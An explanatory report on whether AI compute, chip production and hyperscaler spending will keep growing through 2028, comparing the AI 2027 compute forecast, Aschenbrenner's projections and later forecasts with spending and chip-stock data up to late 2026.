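# Will AI compute and investment keep growing through 2028, and what would that show about fast-takeoff scenarios?

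## What are fast-takeoff scenarios, and why does compute matter to them?

An AI "takeoff" is the period between AI systems that roughly match skilled people and AI systems far beyond them. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Forecasters disagree about how long a takeoff would last. Older discussions reserved "fast" for takeoffs of minutes or days, but now it usually means months to a few years. A fast-takeoff scenario in this newer sense is a forecast in which AI automates AI research and reaches far-superhuman ability within that time.

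Such forecasts depend on compute, the processing capacity that companies use to train, test and run AI models. Companies have been adding compute quickly and at great expense, and in the fast scenarios they keep doing so. Whether they can continue through 2028 depends on ordinary things, such as interest rates and how soon utilities can connect data centers to the grid. It is harder to say what a stall would show about the scenarios.

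### Two pictures of the next few years

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known fast-takeoff scenario, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as it uses its models to do AI research. By early 2026, its AI assistants make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. In March 2027 it has a superhuman coder, a system that does the programming in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough for OpenBrain to run 200,000 copies. With coding automated, the company can quickly build training exercises for the skills the coders lack, such as judging which experiments are worth trying. In August it has a superhuman AI researcher, in November a system vastly better than any human researcher, and in December superintelligence, meaning a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

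The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, was uncertain about its dates. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but its members' median dates were somewhat later, and they thought the events of 2027 could plausibly run about five times slower or faster than in the story. The group's later forecast, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model did.

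Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, hold the leading slow-diffusion view. The central claim of their essay, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes and compares with *AI 2027*, is that AI will spread and transform the world "on the timescale of decades", as earlier general technologies did. They divide the path from invention to effect into four stages: a new method, a product built on it, early adoption by individuals, and the adaptation of organizations, laws and norms. Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, argues that something slows every stage. A capable model may still be too unreliable to sell, people take time to learn a tool, and organizations have to adapt, as factories did before electricity helped them much. The talk also gives an early estimate that around 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5%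 of work hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. After the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, they used their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, to reject support from people who had come round to their view because the model disappointed them. They doubt that researchers are close to AI that improves itself, but they mainly argue that such AI could not remove many of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI, because those obstacles lie outside the system. It seems to follow that neither a collapse in AI spending nor a continued boom would settle whether they are right.

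### What compute consists of

Compute is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the hardware supplement to *AI 2027*, puts the Nvidia H100, the standard high-end AI chip of 2024, at about 10^15 FLOP per second. A person doing one sum a second would need more than 30 million years to do what the chip does in one second. *AI 2027* puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% of its rated speed, which Dean assumes for training, one H100 would need nearly 1,600 years to do that much computation, and ten thousand would need about two months.

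Chips differ in speed, so Dean counts them in H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the processing performance of an H100 counts as two. The unit fits training better than running a finished model, which also depends heavily on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory. Dean uses memory bandwidth instead when he estimates how many AI researchers a company could run at once.

Investment increases compute only as quickly as the slowest part of the supply chain allows. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most AI processors and packages them with stacks of fast memory, which come mainly from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. The finished chips can't run without a data center to house and cool them and a steady supply of electricity. Dean estimates that in 2025 each H100-equivalent has a total cost of ownership of about $25,000 and needs 750 watts. On those figures, a site with 100,000 of them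 costs around $2.5 billion and needs 75 megawatts.

Most of this money is capital spending, or capex, which buys things that last, in this case chips, buildings and power equipment. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, very large cloud companies that build their own data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. According to Dean, Amazon alone announced $100 billion of spending for 2025. Neoclouds are newer, smaller companies, such as CoreWeave, that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out.

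The developers of the best-known models often rent their compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, found that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024 and relied on cloud services. OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Adding such figures to hyperscalers' capital spending can count the same chips twice, once when a hyperscaler buys them and again when a developer rents them.

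Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the global total at the end of 2025. Google and Meta, for instance, use much of their compute for recommender systems, which choose what users see next, and Google also rents some to cloud customers. A leading developer could therefore keep increasing its compute for a while after growth in the world total slowed, by taking a larger share.

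### Training, experiments and running copies

An AI company uses its compute mainly in three ways. It trains new models in long computing runs. It runs experiments, mostly smaller runs that test ideas. And it runs copies of finished models, either for customers or, increasingly in fast-takeoff scenarios, to do the company's own work.

Final training runs can be a small part of an AI company's compute spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and more basic research. The 10% share is a rough guide, because it covers one company in one year and Epoch reconstructed the split partly from press reports. In the June 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, OpenBrain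 also uses more of its compute for experiments (25%) than for running 250,000 AI researchers (6%).

Compute matters to a takeoff even when AI does the research, largely because experiments still need chips and time. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) supposes that a superhuman coder speeds up the writing of code about a hundredfold. Research as a whole speeds up only about fivefold, because someone still has to choose the experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results. For example, a trial run that needs a thousand chips for a week takes just as long when its code is written faster.

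Their definition of the milestone also depends on compute, so a model with the required skill would not qualify at a company with too few chips. For a system to count as a superhuman coder, the company must be able to run thirty times as many copies of it as it has human researchers, using 5% of its compute budget, with each copy finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best engineer.

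### Three claims that people run together

A fast-takeoff scenario like *AI 2027* assumes that compute will keep growing, that more compute yields more capable AI, and that capable AI speeds up its own development. Arguments about the AI boom often treat these as a single claim, but each could fail without the others. The number of chips could keep growing while models stopped getting much better. Even if models improved every year, human judgement or waiting time could still limit research.

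Outsiders can check by 2028 whether compute keeps growing. Listed companies publish their capital spending every quarter, chipmakers report their sales, and a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. Analysts will differ over the totals in H100-equivalents, which are estimates. But if the stock of chips more than doubles each year, no plausible counting error could make it look for long as if it had stopped growing.

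The link from compute to capability is less clear, because software improves at the same time. *AI 2027* attributes about half of recent progress to added compute and half to better algorithms, but nobody observes the two contributions separately. The link also depends on which compute is counted, as GPT-5 shows. Epoch AI judged that its final training run used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous large model, which looks like an advance without added compute. But Epoch also thought it likely that GPT-5's whole development, including experiments, used more, with OpenAI's spending on research compute rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Measured by total development compute, GPT-5 fits the usual pattern of advances coming with more compute.

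Capability is hard to measure. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. *AI 2027* cites a report by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Compute and algorithms both improved throughout those years, so the trend alone gives little idea of what would happen to the horizon if one of them stalled. A real slump in compute before 2028 would help show this, especially if it affected some laboratories but not others.

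The claim that AI speeds up AI research is the hardest to test. *AI 2027* expresses the speedup as a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that a company using AI makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in five weeks without it. No company runs an identical operation without AI for comparison, so estimates rely on surveys, internal records that outsiders rarely see, and judgement. The AI Futures Project pushed back its date for automated coding in significant part because it now expected smaller speedups in the years before full automation. By 2028 there should be better evidence on those early speedups. But the strong version of the claim is about what happens once a superhuman coder exists, so it will remain untested if none has appeared by then.

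In Kokotajlo and Lifland's account, growth in training compute matters mostly for how soon a superhuman coder arrives, because after that a company could draw on the chips it already has. Their takeoff forecast starts with the coder's arrival in March 2027 and assumes no increase in training compute from then on, so further progress comes from better software. Their median is still about one year from the coder to superintelligence, with an 80% range from three months to beyond the end of the century. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which estimates when the coder will arrive, applies only to a world with no government or self-imposed slowdown and no significant disruption to supply chains.

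## How much compute, money and power do the fast scenarios assume?

*AI 2027* assumes that the world's stock of AI chips will grow tenfold, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25x a year. These figures come from Dean's compute forecast, which accompanies the story. He counts every chip at least a quarter as efficient as an H100, regardless of who owns it or how they use it.

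The scenario also assumes that one company gets a growing share of those chips and moves much of its computing power from training and serving customers to research. Together, these two assumptions multiply the compute behind the takeoff by more than growth in the world's stock of chips does, and there is less evidence for them.

### Where the tenfold rise comes from

Dean gets 2.25x by multiplying growth in chip efficiency (1.35x a year) by growth in chip production (1.65x). Efficiency means processing performance per unit area of silicon, and production means the total area that manufacturers turn into AI chips.

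The efficiency figure extends a historical trend that Epoch AI measured, and Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected the standard chip of 2027, from Nvidia's Rubin generation, to perform about six times as many operations per second as an H100. But it has about 2.4 times as much silicon, so its performance per unit of area is only 2.5 times as high. Growth of 1.35x a year for three years gives about the same improvement.

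Dean bases his production estimate on whichever of three supplies grows slowest: the silicon wafers that become processors, advanced packaging or fast memory. He thought wafers would not hold production back before 2028. TSMC had announced that it would expand packaging by 1.6x a year, and SK Hynix expected demand for its memory to grow at about the same rate. Dean thought both would exceed these rates and double their output each year, but he divided this by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which gives about 1.65x a year. His two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving the estimate close to the manufacturers' own figures, so it looks fairly conservative.

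Strictly, the two growth rates describe the chips that manufacturers make each year. The stock keeps pace only if each year's production is much larger than the last, as it is in Dean's forecast:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in the year (H100-equivalents) | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| World stock at the end of the year (H100-equivalents) | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| AI data-center spending | $400B | $600B | $1T |
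| Power for AI data centers | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

By the end of 2027, more than half of the world's AI compute would be less than a year old, so a single bad year for production would slow growth sharply.

On Dean's path, the stock of compute grows 5.6x between 2025 and 2027, while power grows 4.1x and spending grows 2.5x, or about 1.6x a year. Power and spending grow more slowly because new chips do more computation per watt and per dollar. Dean expects the hardware cost of an H100-equivalent to fall from $25,000 to $15,000 over the same two years. Comparing the growth of capital spending with the 2.25x figure would therefore make a buildout that is on schedule appear to be falling behind.

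Dean estimates that about 50 GW of AI data centers' 2027 power demand will be in the United States. He expects total US generating capacity to grow by 70 GW, from 1.28 to 1.35 terawatts. The data centers' demand would equal about 3.5% of that total, but more than half of the added capacity.

The stock grows fastest in 2027, by 2.5x, partly because of an assumption from the scenario. Dean assumes that AI companies will by then use AI to design specialized chips, making the average new chip 2.4 times as efficient as an H100, compared with 2.2 times on the trend alone. Without this assumption, production in 2027 would be about 55 million, so the tenfold rise hardly depends on it. But the production forecast depends on the scenario slightly more than Dean's description suggests.

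### A growing share for the leading company

Each company trains its models on only part of the world's stock. Dean expects the leading AI company's compute to grow 3.4x a year, because the world's stock grows 2.25x a year and the company's share of it grows about 1.5x. In his example, OpenAI goes from about 460,000 H100-equivalents (5% of the world total) at the end of 2024 to about 20 million (20%) at the end of 2027. Elsewhere in the forecast, he has the share growing 1.4x a year, which would increase the company's compute 31-fold over three years instead of 38-fold.

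Some of the leading companies' gains come at the expense of smaller users. Dean projects that the share held by American users outside the big AI developers will fall from 23% to 11%. Large companies also reassign chips they already own. He expects Google to devote 90% of its compute to developing general AI by 2027, up from around 30% in 2024. This could triple the compute available to Google's researchers without any new chips.

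The growing share also depends on revenue. Because compute gets cheaper, the leading company can increase its compute 3.4x a year by increasing its spending about 2.5x, from $16 billion in 2025 to $40 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027. Dean projects that its revenue will grow even faster, from $14 billion to $45 billion and then $140 billion, exceeding its compute spending from 2026. He cites the forecasting group FutureSearch, which found that growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue in four years would be the fastest such rise ever, but would fit a trend toward faster rises.

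So far, the leading companies' share of AI compute seems to be growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, and that OpenAI internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-center capacity for 2027. Dean assumes his leading company will have about 10 GW at the end of that year.

A company's share of the world's AI compute can't keep growing for long, however. If its share grew 1.5x a year, a company with 20% would have all of it in four years. Even if that happened, its compute could grow no faster than the world's from the end of 2031.

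### What the company does with its chips

Dean uses the leading company's compute to estimate the size of its training runs. In this estimate, the company finishes a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026, about 200 times the size of GPT-4's, and one of 2 × 10^28 FLOP by March 2027, about 1,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

The second figure is easy to reproduce. During that run the world has an average of 38 million H100-equivalents, and the company uses 14% of them, or 5.3 million. It uses 36% of those, about 1.9 million, for training. Running at 40% of their rated speed, these would perform 2.4 × 10^28 operations in a year, close to Dean's total.

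After March 2027 the training runs stop getting bigger. Two further models each add about 10^28 FLOP of training, half as much as the run before them, and most of this goes into teaching new skills to a model the company already has. The company uses its new chips for research. Dean estimates that experiments take 4% of its compute in 2024 and 35% in the last quarter of 2027. Total compute also grows, from an average of 250,000 H100-equivalents to 15 million, so the compute for experiments rises about 500-fold, from 10,000 H100-equivalents to more than 5 million. The share for running the AI researchers stays at 6% throughout 2027, because running more of them would leave too few chips to test their ideas. The share for serving customers falls from 33% in 2024 to 13%.

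Some of these steps are better supported by evidence than others. Dean calls his forecasts of chip production and of each company's share "uncertain but informed", and relatively independent of *AI 2027*. He calls the division of compute inside the company "exploratory", meaning a best guess. He labels his projections of training runs, costs and power "informed", but warns in his summary that they depend heavily on AI progressing as it does in the story. The training-run projections also depend on his exploratory guess that about 40% of compute goes to training.

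If the world has 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, that will confirm the best-supported part of the forecast. The 500-fold rise in experiment compute would still be uncertain, because it also requires a company to win a much larger share of the chips and hold many of them back from paying customers. The takeoff part of the forecast depends on that rise, because the AI researchers have to wait for experiments.

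### The slowdown after 2027

Dean expected growth in AI chip production to slow from 1.65x a year to around 1.25x. In 2023 AI chips took up only about 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines, so their makers could expand for years by using more of the existing factories. He thought their share might approach 40% by 2027, after which growth would slow because it would depend more on new factories.

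This 1.25x refers to the area of silicon. If compute per unit of area also kept growing by 1.35x a year, annual production in H100-equivalents would still grow by about 1.7x. Manufacturers would make about 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and the stock would double. Even after the slowdown Dean predicts, the stock would therefore grow only slightly less than 2.25x that year, although its growth would keep slowing in later years.

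In the story, the decisive events come before any of this, between March and December 2027. The world would have around 50 million H100-equivalents when the superhuman coder arrives. The story as written requires the fast growth to last only until about the end of 2027, though that date is slightly uncertain because the summary of research on the AI 2027 website dates general superintelligence to 2028.

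A company that automated its coding in 2029 or 2030 would have far more chips than OpenBrain has in March 2027, but the chip supply would be growing more slowly, and the company would have less room to increase its share of it. The assumption of fast compute growth through 2028 therefore matters most to forecasts with later dates than *AI 2027*.

### Forecasts that look further ahead

Before *AI 2027*, the best-known projection of this kind was Leopold Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in June 2024 in Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. He started from the cluster that trained GPT-4 and let the largest training cluster grow by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2x, every year:

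| Year | Largest training cluster (H100-equivalents) | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 10,000 | about $500M | about 10 MW |
| 2024 | about 100,000 | billions | about 100 MW |
| 2026 | about 1 million | tens of billions | about 1 GW |
| 2028 | about 10 million | hundreds of billions | about 10 GW |
| 2030 | about 100 million | over $1T | about 100 GW |

Aschenbrenner called these rough, back-of-the-envelope calculations. He extended a trend and then checked whether industry could supply it, whereas Dean starts from what suppliers can make. The trend has held up well so far. According to a June 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's rate. He may have underestimated what such sites can do. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* used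 newer data and found that a data center on the scale he expected for 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than he had thought.

Aschenbrenner's second table covers the whole world. In it, annual AI investment roughly doubles each year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. Dean's path is similar up to 2027, when world spending reaches about $1 trillion in both. Aschenbrenner compared that amount, about 3% of US GDP, with the Apollo program, which took 0.4% at its peak.

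The two forecasts diverge in 2028. By then AI chips would need about as many wafers as TSMC's entire leading-edge output in 2024, and by 2030 four times as many. Dean cites the wafer shortage as a reason growth would slow. Aschenbrenner thought the industry could overcome it by building dozens of new factories, which might cost more than $1 trillion, and his main worry was that TSMC would not try. He projected that AI would use about 20% of US electricity in 2028 and, in 2030, as much as the whole country generated.

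The last rows of Aschenbrenner's tables matter less to the fast scenarios than the size of the figures suggests. He thought it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing around $100 billion or less would be enough for AGI, meaning AI that can do almost everything people can. The trillion-dollar cluster was for superintelligence, or in case AGI turned out to be harder than he expected.

Lead times are another general reason to doubt straight-line projections like these. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger projects take longer to get from first plans to a working product. When a data center costs hundreds of billions of dollars and nobody knows what it will earn, investors are likely to build part of it and see how the product sells before deciding whether to build more. Each round of waiting slows growth, even if money and materials are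 available. This seems right for a single enormous cluster, but it applies less to the world's total stock of AI compute, which many companies can expand at once with moderate-sized projects.

The AI Futures Project has lowered the growth it assumes. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced its newer model, says that limits on chip production, investment and energy might soon slow the growth of compute. With Lifland's settings, the typical date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About one of those five years comes from slower growth in the leading company's compute and workforce. Another comes from counting experiment compute, which the old model left out, as an input to software progress. The other three come mostly from the smaller early speedups the group now expects, and have little to do with chip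 supply.

Compute also matters more during takeoff in the new model, because it now keeps growing after takeoff begins. In some simulations, AI that can do all the research reaches superintelligence within months. In others, progress stalls and reaching superintelligence requires more chips. Kokotajlo suspects that a late takeoff might be especially fast because so much compute would have accumulated by then, but in the model, later takeoffs tend to be slower.

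The group has since moved its dates closer again. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They list new measurements of time horizons as a reason and, in Kokotajlo's case, a lower estimate of the horizon that full automation requires. They do not list chip supply or the leading company's compute. Both new dates are later than when Dean expected chip production to slow, Kokotajlo's by a few months and Lifland's by more than two years.

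*Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, describes a more gradual path. In its compute forecast, Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues (2026) estimate that the world had about 30 GW of AI data-center capacity at the start of 2026, twice the figure in Dean's table for the end of 2025. They expect about 370 GW by 2031. They estimate that annual growth was 3.4x in the past and is around 2.2x now, and they expect it to fall to 1.25x by 2031, mainly because the machines that print the most advanced chips are scarce.

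Their 1.25x is a much sharper slowdown than Dean's figure, though the two are easy to confuse. Dean's is the growth in how much silicon manufacturers turn into AI chips each year, while theirs is the growth of the entire installed stock, measured in gigawatts. Newer chips do more with each watt, so the stock would grow somewhat faster in H100-equivalents.

Juijn and colleagues also report that the AI Futures Project's 2025 projections reached 435 GW by 2030, and they adopt a lower path in line with the group's forthcoming work. An earlier draft of Juijn and colleagues' forecast gives the group's newer figure, then unpublished, as 300 GW. The reduction makes sense because 435 GW is hard to reconcile with Dean's slowdown. His table shows 33 GW added in 2027. If the amount added then grew by 1.25x each year, in line with chip production, the total in 2030 would be about 220 GW, half the 2025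 projection.

Even on this slower path, the world's AI capacity grows more than tenfold by 2031. Dean expected his tenfold increase to take two years and nine months, while Juijn and colleagues allow roughly twice as long for theirs. The forecasts use different units, but all of these forecasters expect much more compute and disagree mainly about how soon it will arrive.

### What it would take to keep the pace in 2028

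Dean's yearly table stops at 2027, but its last column allows a simple calculation for 2028. Suppose the world ends 2027 with 100 million H100-equivalents, having made 60 million of them and spent $1 trillion that year. Suppose also that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation in 2028 as in 2027, the average improvement Dean assumes. The calculation ignores retirements. If chips last about four years, as Dean assumes, the chips retired in 2028 would be mostly those made in 2024, about 5% of the stock.

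| In 2028 | New H100-equivalents | Stock at the end of the year | Growth of the stock | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth holds at 2.25x | 125M | 225M | 2.25x | $1.5T |
| Chip production slows as Dean expects | about 100M | about 200M | 2.0x | $1.2T |
| Spending stays flat | 84M | 184M | 1.8x | $1T |
| Production stays flat | 60M | 160M | 1.6x | $0.7T |
| Production halves | 30M | 130M | 1.3x | $0.4T |

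To keep growth at 2.25x in 2028, manufacturers would have to make more than twice as many H100-equivalents as in 2027, and buyers would have to spend about 50% more. The spending estimate is sensitive to chip prices. Dean thought competition for chips might limit the improvement in compute per dollar to 1.2x in 2027, and if the same happened in 2028, buyers would have to spend about $1.7 trillion. If energy efficiency improved by 1.26x, the yearly gain that Dean takes from Epoch AI, the new chips would need around 55 GW of power, compared with 33 GW for the 2027 chips.

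At the other end of the table, the stock of AI compute still grows substantially after a severe drop in spending. If each dollar buys 1.4x as much compute as the year before, buyers could cut spending by almost 30% and still get as many H100-equivalents, and the stock would grow 1.6x. Even if production halved, which would mean a fall of more than 60% in spending, the world would end 2028 with 30% more AI compute than it had at the start of the year. The stock would shrink only if companies switched off or retired chips faster than they installed new ones.

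The leading company's compute could grow faster than the world's. If its share still grew by 1.5x in 2028, its compute would grow 2.4x if world compute production stayed flat and almost 2x if production halved. But its share might not grow in a slump, because its access to other people's chips depends on its revenue and on lenders' willingness to keep funding it.

A lasting stall would slow growth more than the table shows. If manufacturers made 60 million H100-equivalents every year from 2027 onwards, the stock would grow 1.6x in 2028, but less than 1.4x in 2029 and less than 1.3x in 2030, because the same production would be added to a larger stock each year.

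## Has the buildout kept to the assumed path so far?

By late October 2026 the buildout was close to the path in Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, and ahead of it on some measures. Companies are spending more than he assumed, and AI data centers probably use more power than he projected. The stock of AI chips entered 2026 slightly below his figure but was growing faster than he expected. The evidence is weakest for the leading companies' training runs and experiments, which matter most to the takeoff scenario.

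### Spending in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a regular tally of the four companies' results.

| | Capital spending, Q3 2026 | Change in a year | Guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7B | +118% | about $220B |
| Alphabet | $51.4B | +114% | $195–205B |
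| Microsoft | $45.2B | about +30% | about $170B |
| Meta | $34.9B | +80% | $135–145B |
| All four | $210B | +84% | $720–740B |

In January the four planned to spend around $640 billion in 2026, and they have since raised that by about $90 billion. Fitzgerald notes that their third-quarter spending alone was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. On current guidance, their annual spending will have nearly tripled in two years, growing about 1.7x a year. Dean assumed growth of about 1.6x a year.

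Microsoft's forecast of about $170 billion in spending is for calendar 2026. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Amy Hood, the company's chief financial officer, expects more than $50 billion of spending in the last quarter of 2026 and therefore about $170 billion for the calendar year. Microsoft spent $31.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise*, then $41 billion and $45.2 billion in the next two, so another $50 billion or so brings the total to about $170 billion. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026), a news report from Taiwan, wrongly gives the figure as the forecast for the fiscal year that ends in June 2027 in one place and for calendar 2027 in another. A forecast of $170 billion for calendar 2027 would mean that Microsoft planned no increase over 2026, but Hood expected spending to accelerate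 in the first half of 2027.

Dean forecast what the whole world would spend on AI data centers ($600 billion in 2026), while the four companies report everything they spend on long-lived assets, so the totals are not directly comparable. The four would reach his figure on their own if about 82% of their spending went to AI. The research firm TrendForce expects nine companies (these four plus Oracle and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) to spend $957 billion in 2026, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The nine would match Dean's figure if 63% of their spending went to AI, even without counting what neoclouds and AI developers buy for themselves. The true share seems very unlikely to be low enough to put spending behind Dean's path.

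### Projections for 2027 and 2028

TrendForce expects the same nine companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, an increase of 60%, rather than the 50% it had forecast earlier. Bank of America estimates that "hyperscalers" will spend up to $1.163 trillion, according to the Italian outlet LaC News24 (2026), which doesn't list the companies. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for his four companies, unless the industry deliberately slows down. Much of the gap between these forecasts is probably because they cover different companies. Dean's path requires $1 trillion of AI spending worldwide in 2027, which is two thirds of TrendForce's total.

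The companies themselves have been vaguer. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. UDN reports that Alphabet's spending will exceed $300 billion, but in the statement it quotes, Alphabet's finance chief does not give that figure and promises details with the next quarterly results.

Companies' commitments and forecasts suggest that the largest ones are planning for growth through 2028. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. These run over several years and include energy and goods for resale, so they can't be converted into a yearly figure. CNA reports that Microsoft had $329 billion of data-center leases that had not yet begun. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, thinks its cloud arm, AWS, can grow by more than 40% in both 2027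 and 2028, which would be difficult without much more capacity. But these companies' free cash flow is already falling sharply, and plans of this size depend on being able to keep borrowing.

### Why capital spending is a poor measure of compute

Much capital spending has little to do with AI. More than 25% of Amazon's third-quarter capital spending was outside AWS. Microsoft spends about three quarters of its total on short-lived equipment, but that includes CPUs as well as AI chips. Hood named CPUs first when she explained why spending would accelerate in 2027. Some CPU spending supports AI, because AI agents need CPUs to run the programs they use, but it doesn't add to a count of H100-equivalents.

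Leases further complicate capital spending figures. Accountants usually treat a lease that covers most of a building's useful life as a finance lease, which is close to a purchase. They treat a shorter one as an operating lease, which is more like ordinary rent. Microsoft includes finance leases in its capital spending, at full value on the day they start, and leaves out operating leases.

In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) extended the expected life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease, for example, now covers only 60% of a building's expected life instead of all of it, so more of the company's future leases will count as rent rather than capital spending. Microsoft therefore lowered its capital spending forecast for calendar 2026 from $190 billion, a figure reported by CNA, to about $175 billion, although its investment plans had not changed. The later cut to $170 billion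 reflected a real delay, which Hood attributed to late deliveries of computing capacity from outside suppliers.

Other companies count capital spending differently. Amazon's guidance of $220 billion covers cash spending, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon includes finance leases, so subtracting Fitzgerald's figure from the guidance gives a misleading result for the fourth quarter. Meta owns only 20% of two large data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which have an expected cost of $41 billion. It will rent the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald was unsure whether even the 20% would appear in Meta's reported capital spending.

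Two companies can also count the same chips as capital spending. If a neocloud buys chips and leases them to Microsoft under a finance lease, both may report them. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that Alphabet now sells systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, to other data-center operators. Those chips add to the world's compute, but they count as the buyers' capital spending because Alphabet sells them as products.

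Prices may distort the comparison most. Microsoft said in both July and October that higher component prices were adding to its capital spending, naming memory and storage in October. A company that pays more for the same memory reports higher spending but gets no more compute. Dean's table instead implies that data-center spending per H100-equivalent falls by a third, from about $36,000 for those made in 2025 to $24,000 for those made in 2026. If higher memory prices cancelled that fall completely, $600 billion would buy only about 16 million H100-equivalents in 2026, where Dean expected 25 million, and buying 25 million would cost about $900 billion. This is an extreme case, because newer chips still do more work per dollar even when their memory is expensive. But spending could run well ahead of the assumed path while compute only matched it.

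Spending also takes time to add computing capacity. Around 35% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years, and a building may be under construction long before any servers run in it. Microsoft's capital spending from April to June was more than 70% higher than a year earlier, yet in July it expected to double its total capacity over two years, or about 1.4x a year. The gap should narrow somewhat as unfinished sites open, and newer chips do more computation per watt. Even so, 70% is far off as an estimate of growth in Microsoft's computing capacity.

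### The stock of chips

Counting chips avoids most of these problems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* adds up the AI chips sold or delivered by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, using company reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. It puts the world's accumulated total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the release to January 8, 2026. Dean's figure for the end of 2025 was 18 million.

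The shortfall is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that suits AI. It cautions that different chips have different strengths and weaknesses, which a single rating can't capture. Epoch also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though there are far fewer of these than of Google's and Amazon's. The figure of "more than 15 million" is a lower bound.

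Growth has been faster than the 2.25x a year Dean assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, and that companies installed 2.7 times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024. If the stock tripled to about 15 million, it grew by about 10 million from about 5 million. Dean's table has 11 million made in 2025, added to a starting stock of about 7 million. So he was nearly right about production, and most of the gap between his year-end stock and Epoch's comes from his higher starting point.

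How much this matters for 2027 depends on whether the faster growth lasts. Starting from 15 million at the end of 2025:

| Growth in the stock | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25x a year, as Dean assumed | 34M | 76M |
| 2.6x a year | 39M | 100M |
| 3x a year, as in 2025 | 45M | 135M |
| Dean's path | 40M | 100M |

The stock would need to grow about 2.6x a year to reach 100 million on time. If growth fell straight back to 2.25x, the stock would be a quarter below Dean's figure at the end of 2027 but would reach 100 million only about four months late. A lower starting stock has little effect on the dates as long as growth stays this fast, but a lasting fall in the growth rate would have a much larger effect.

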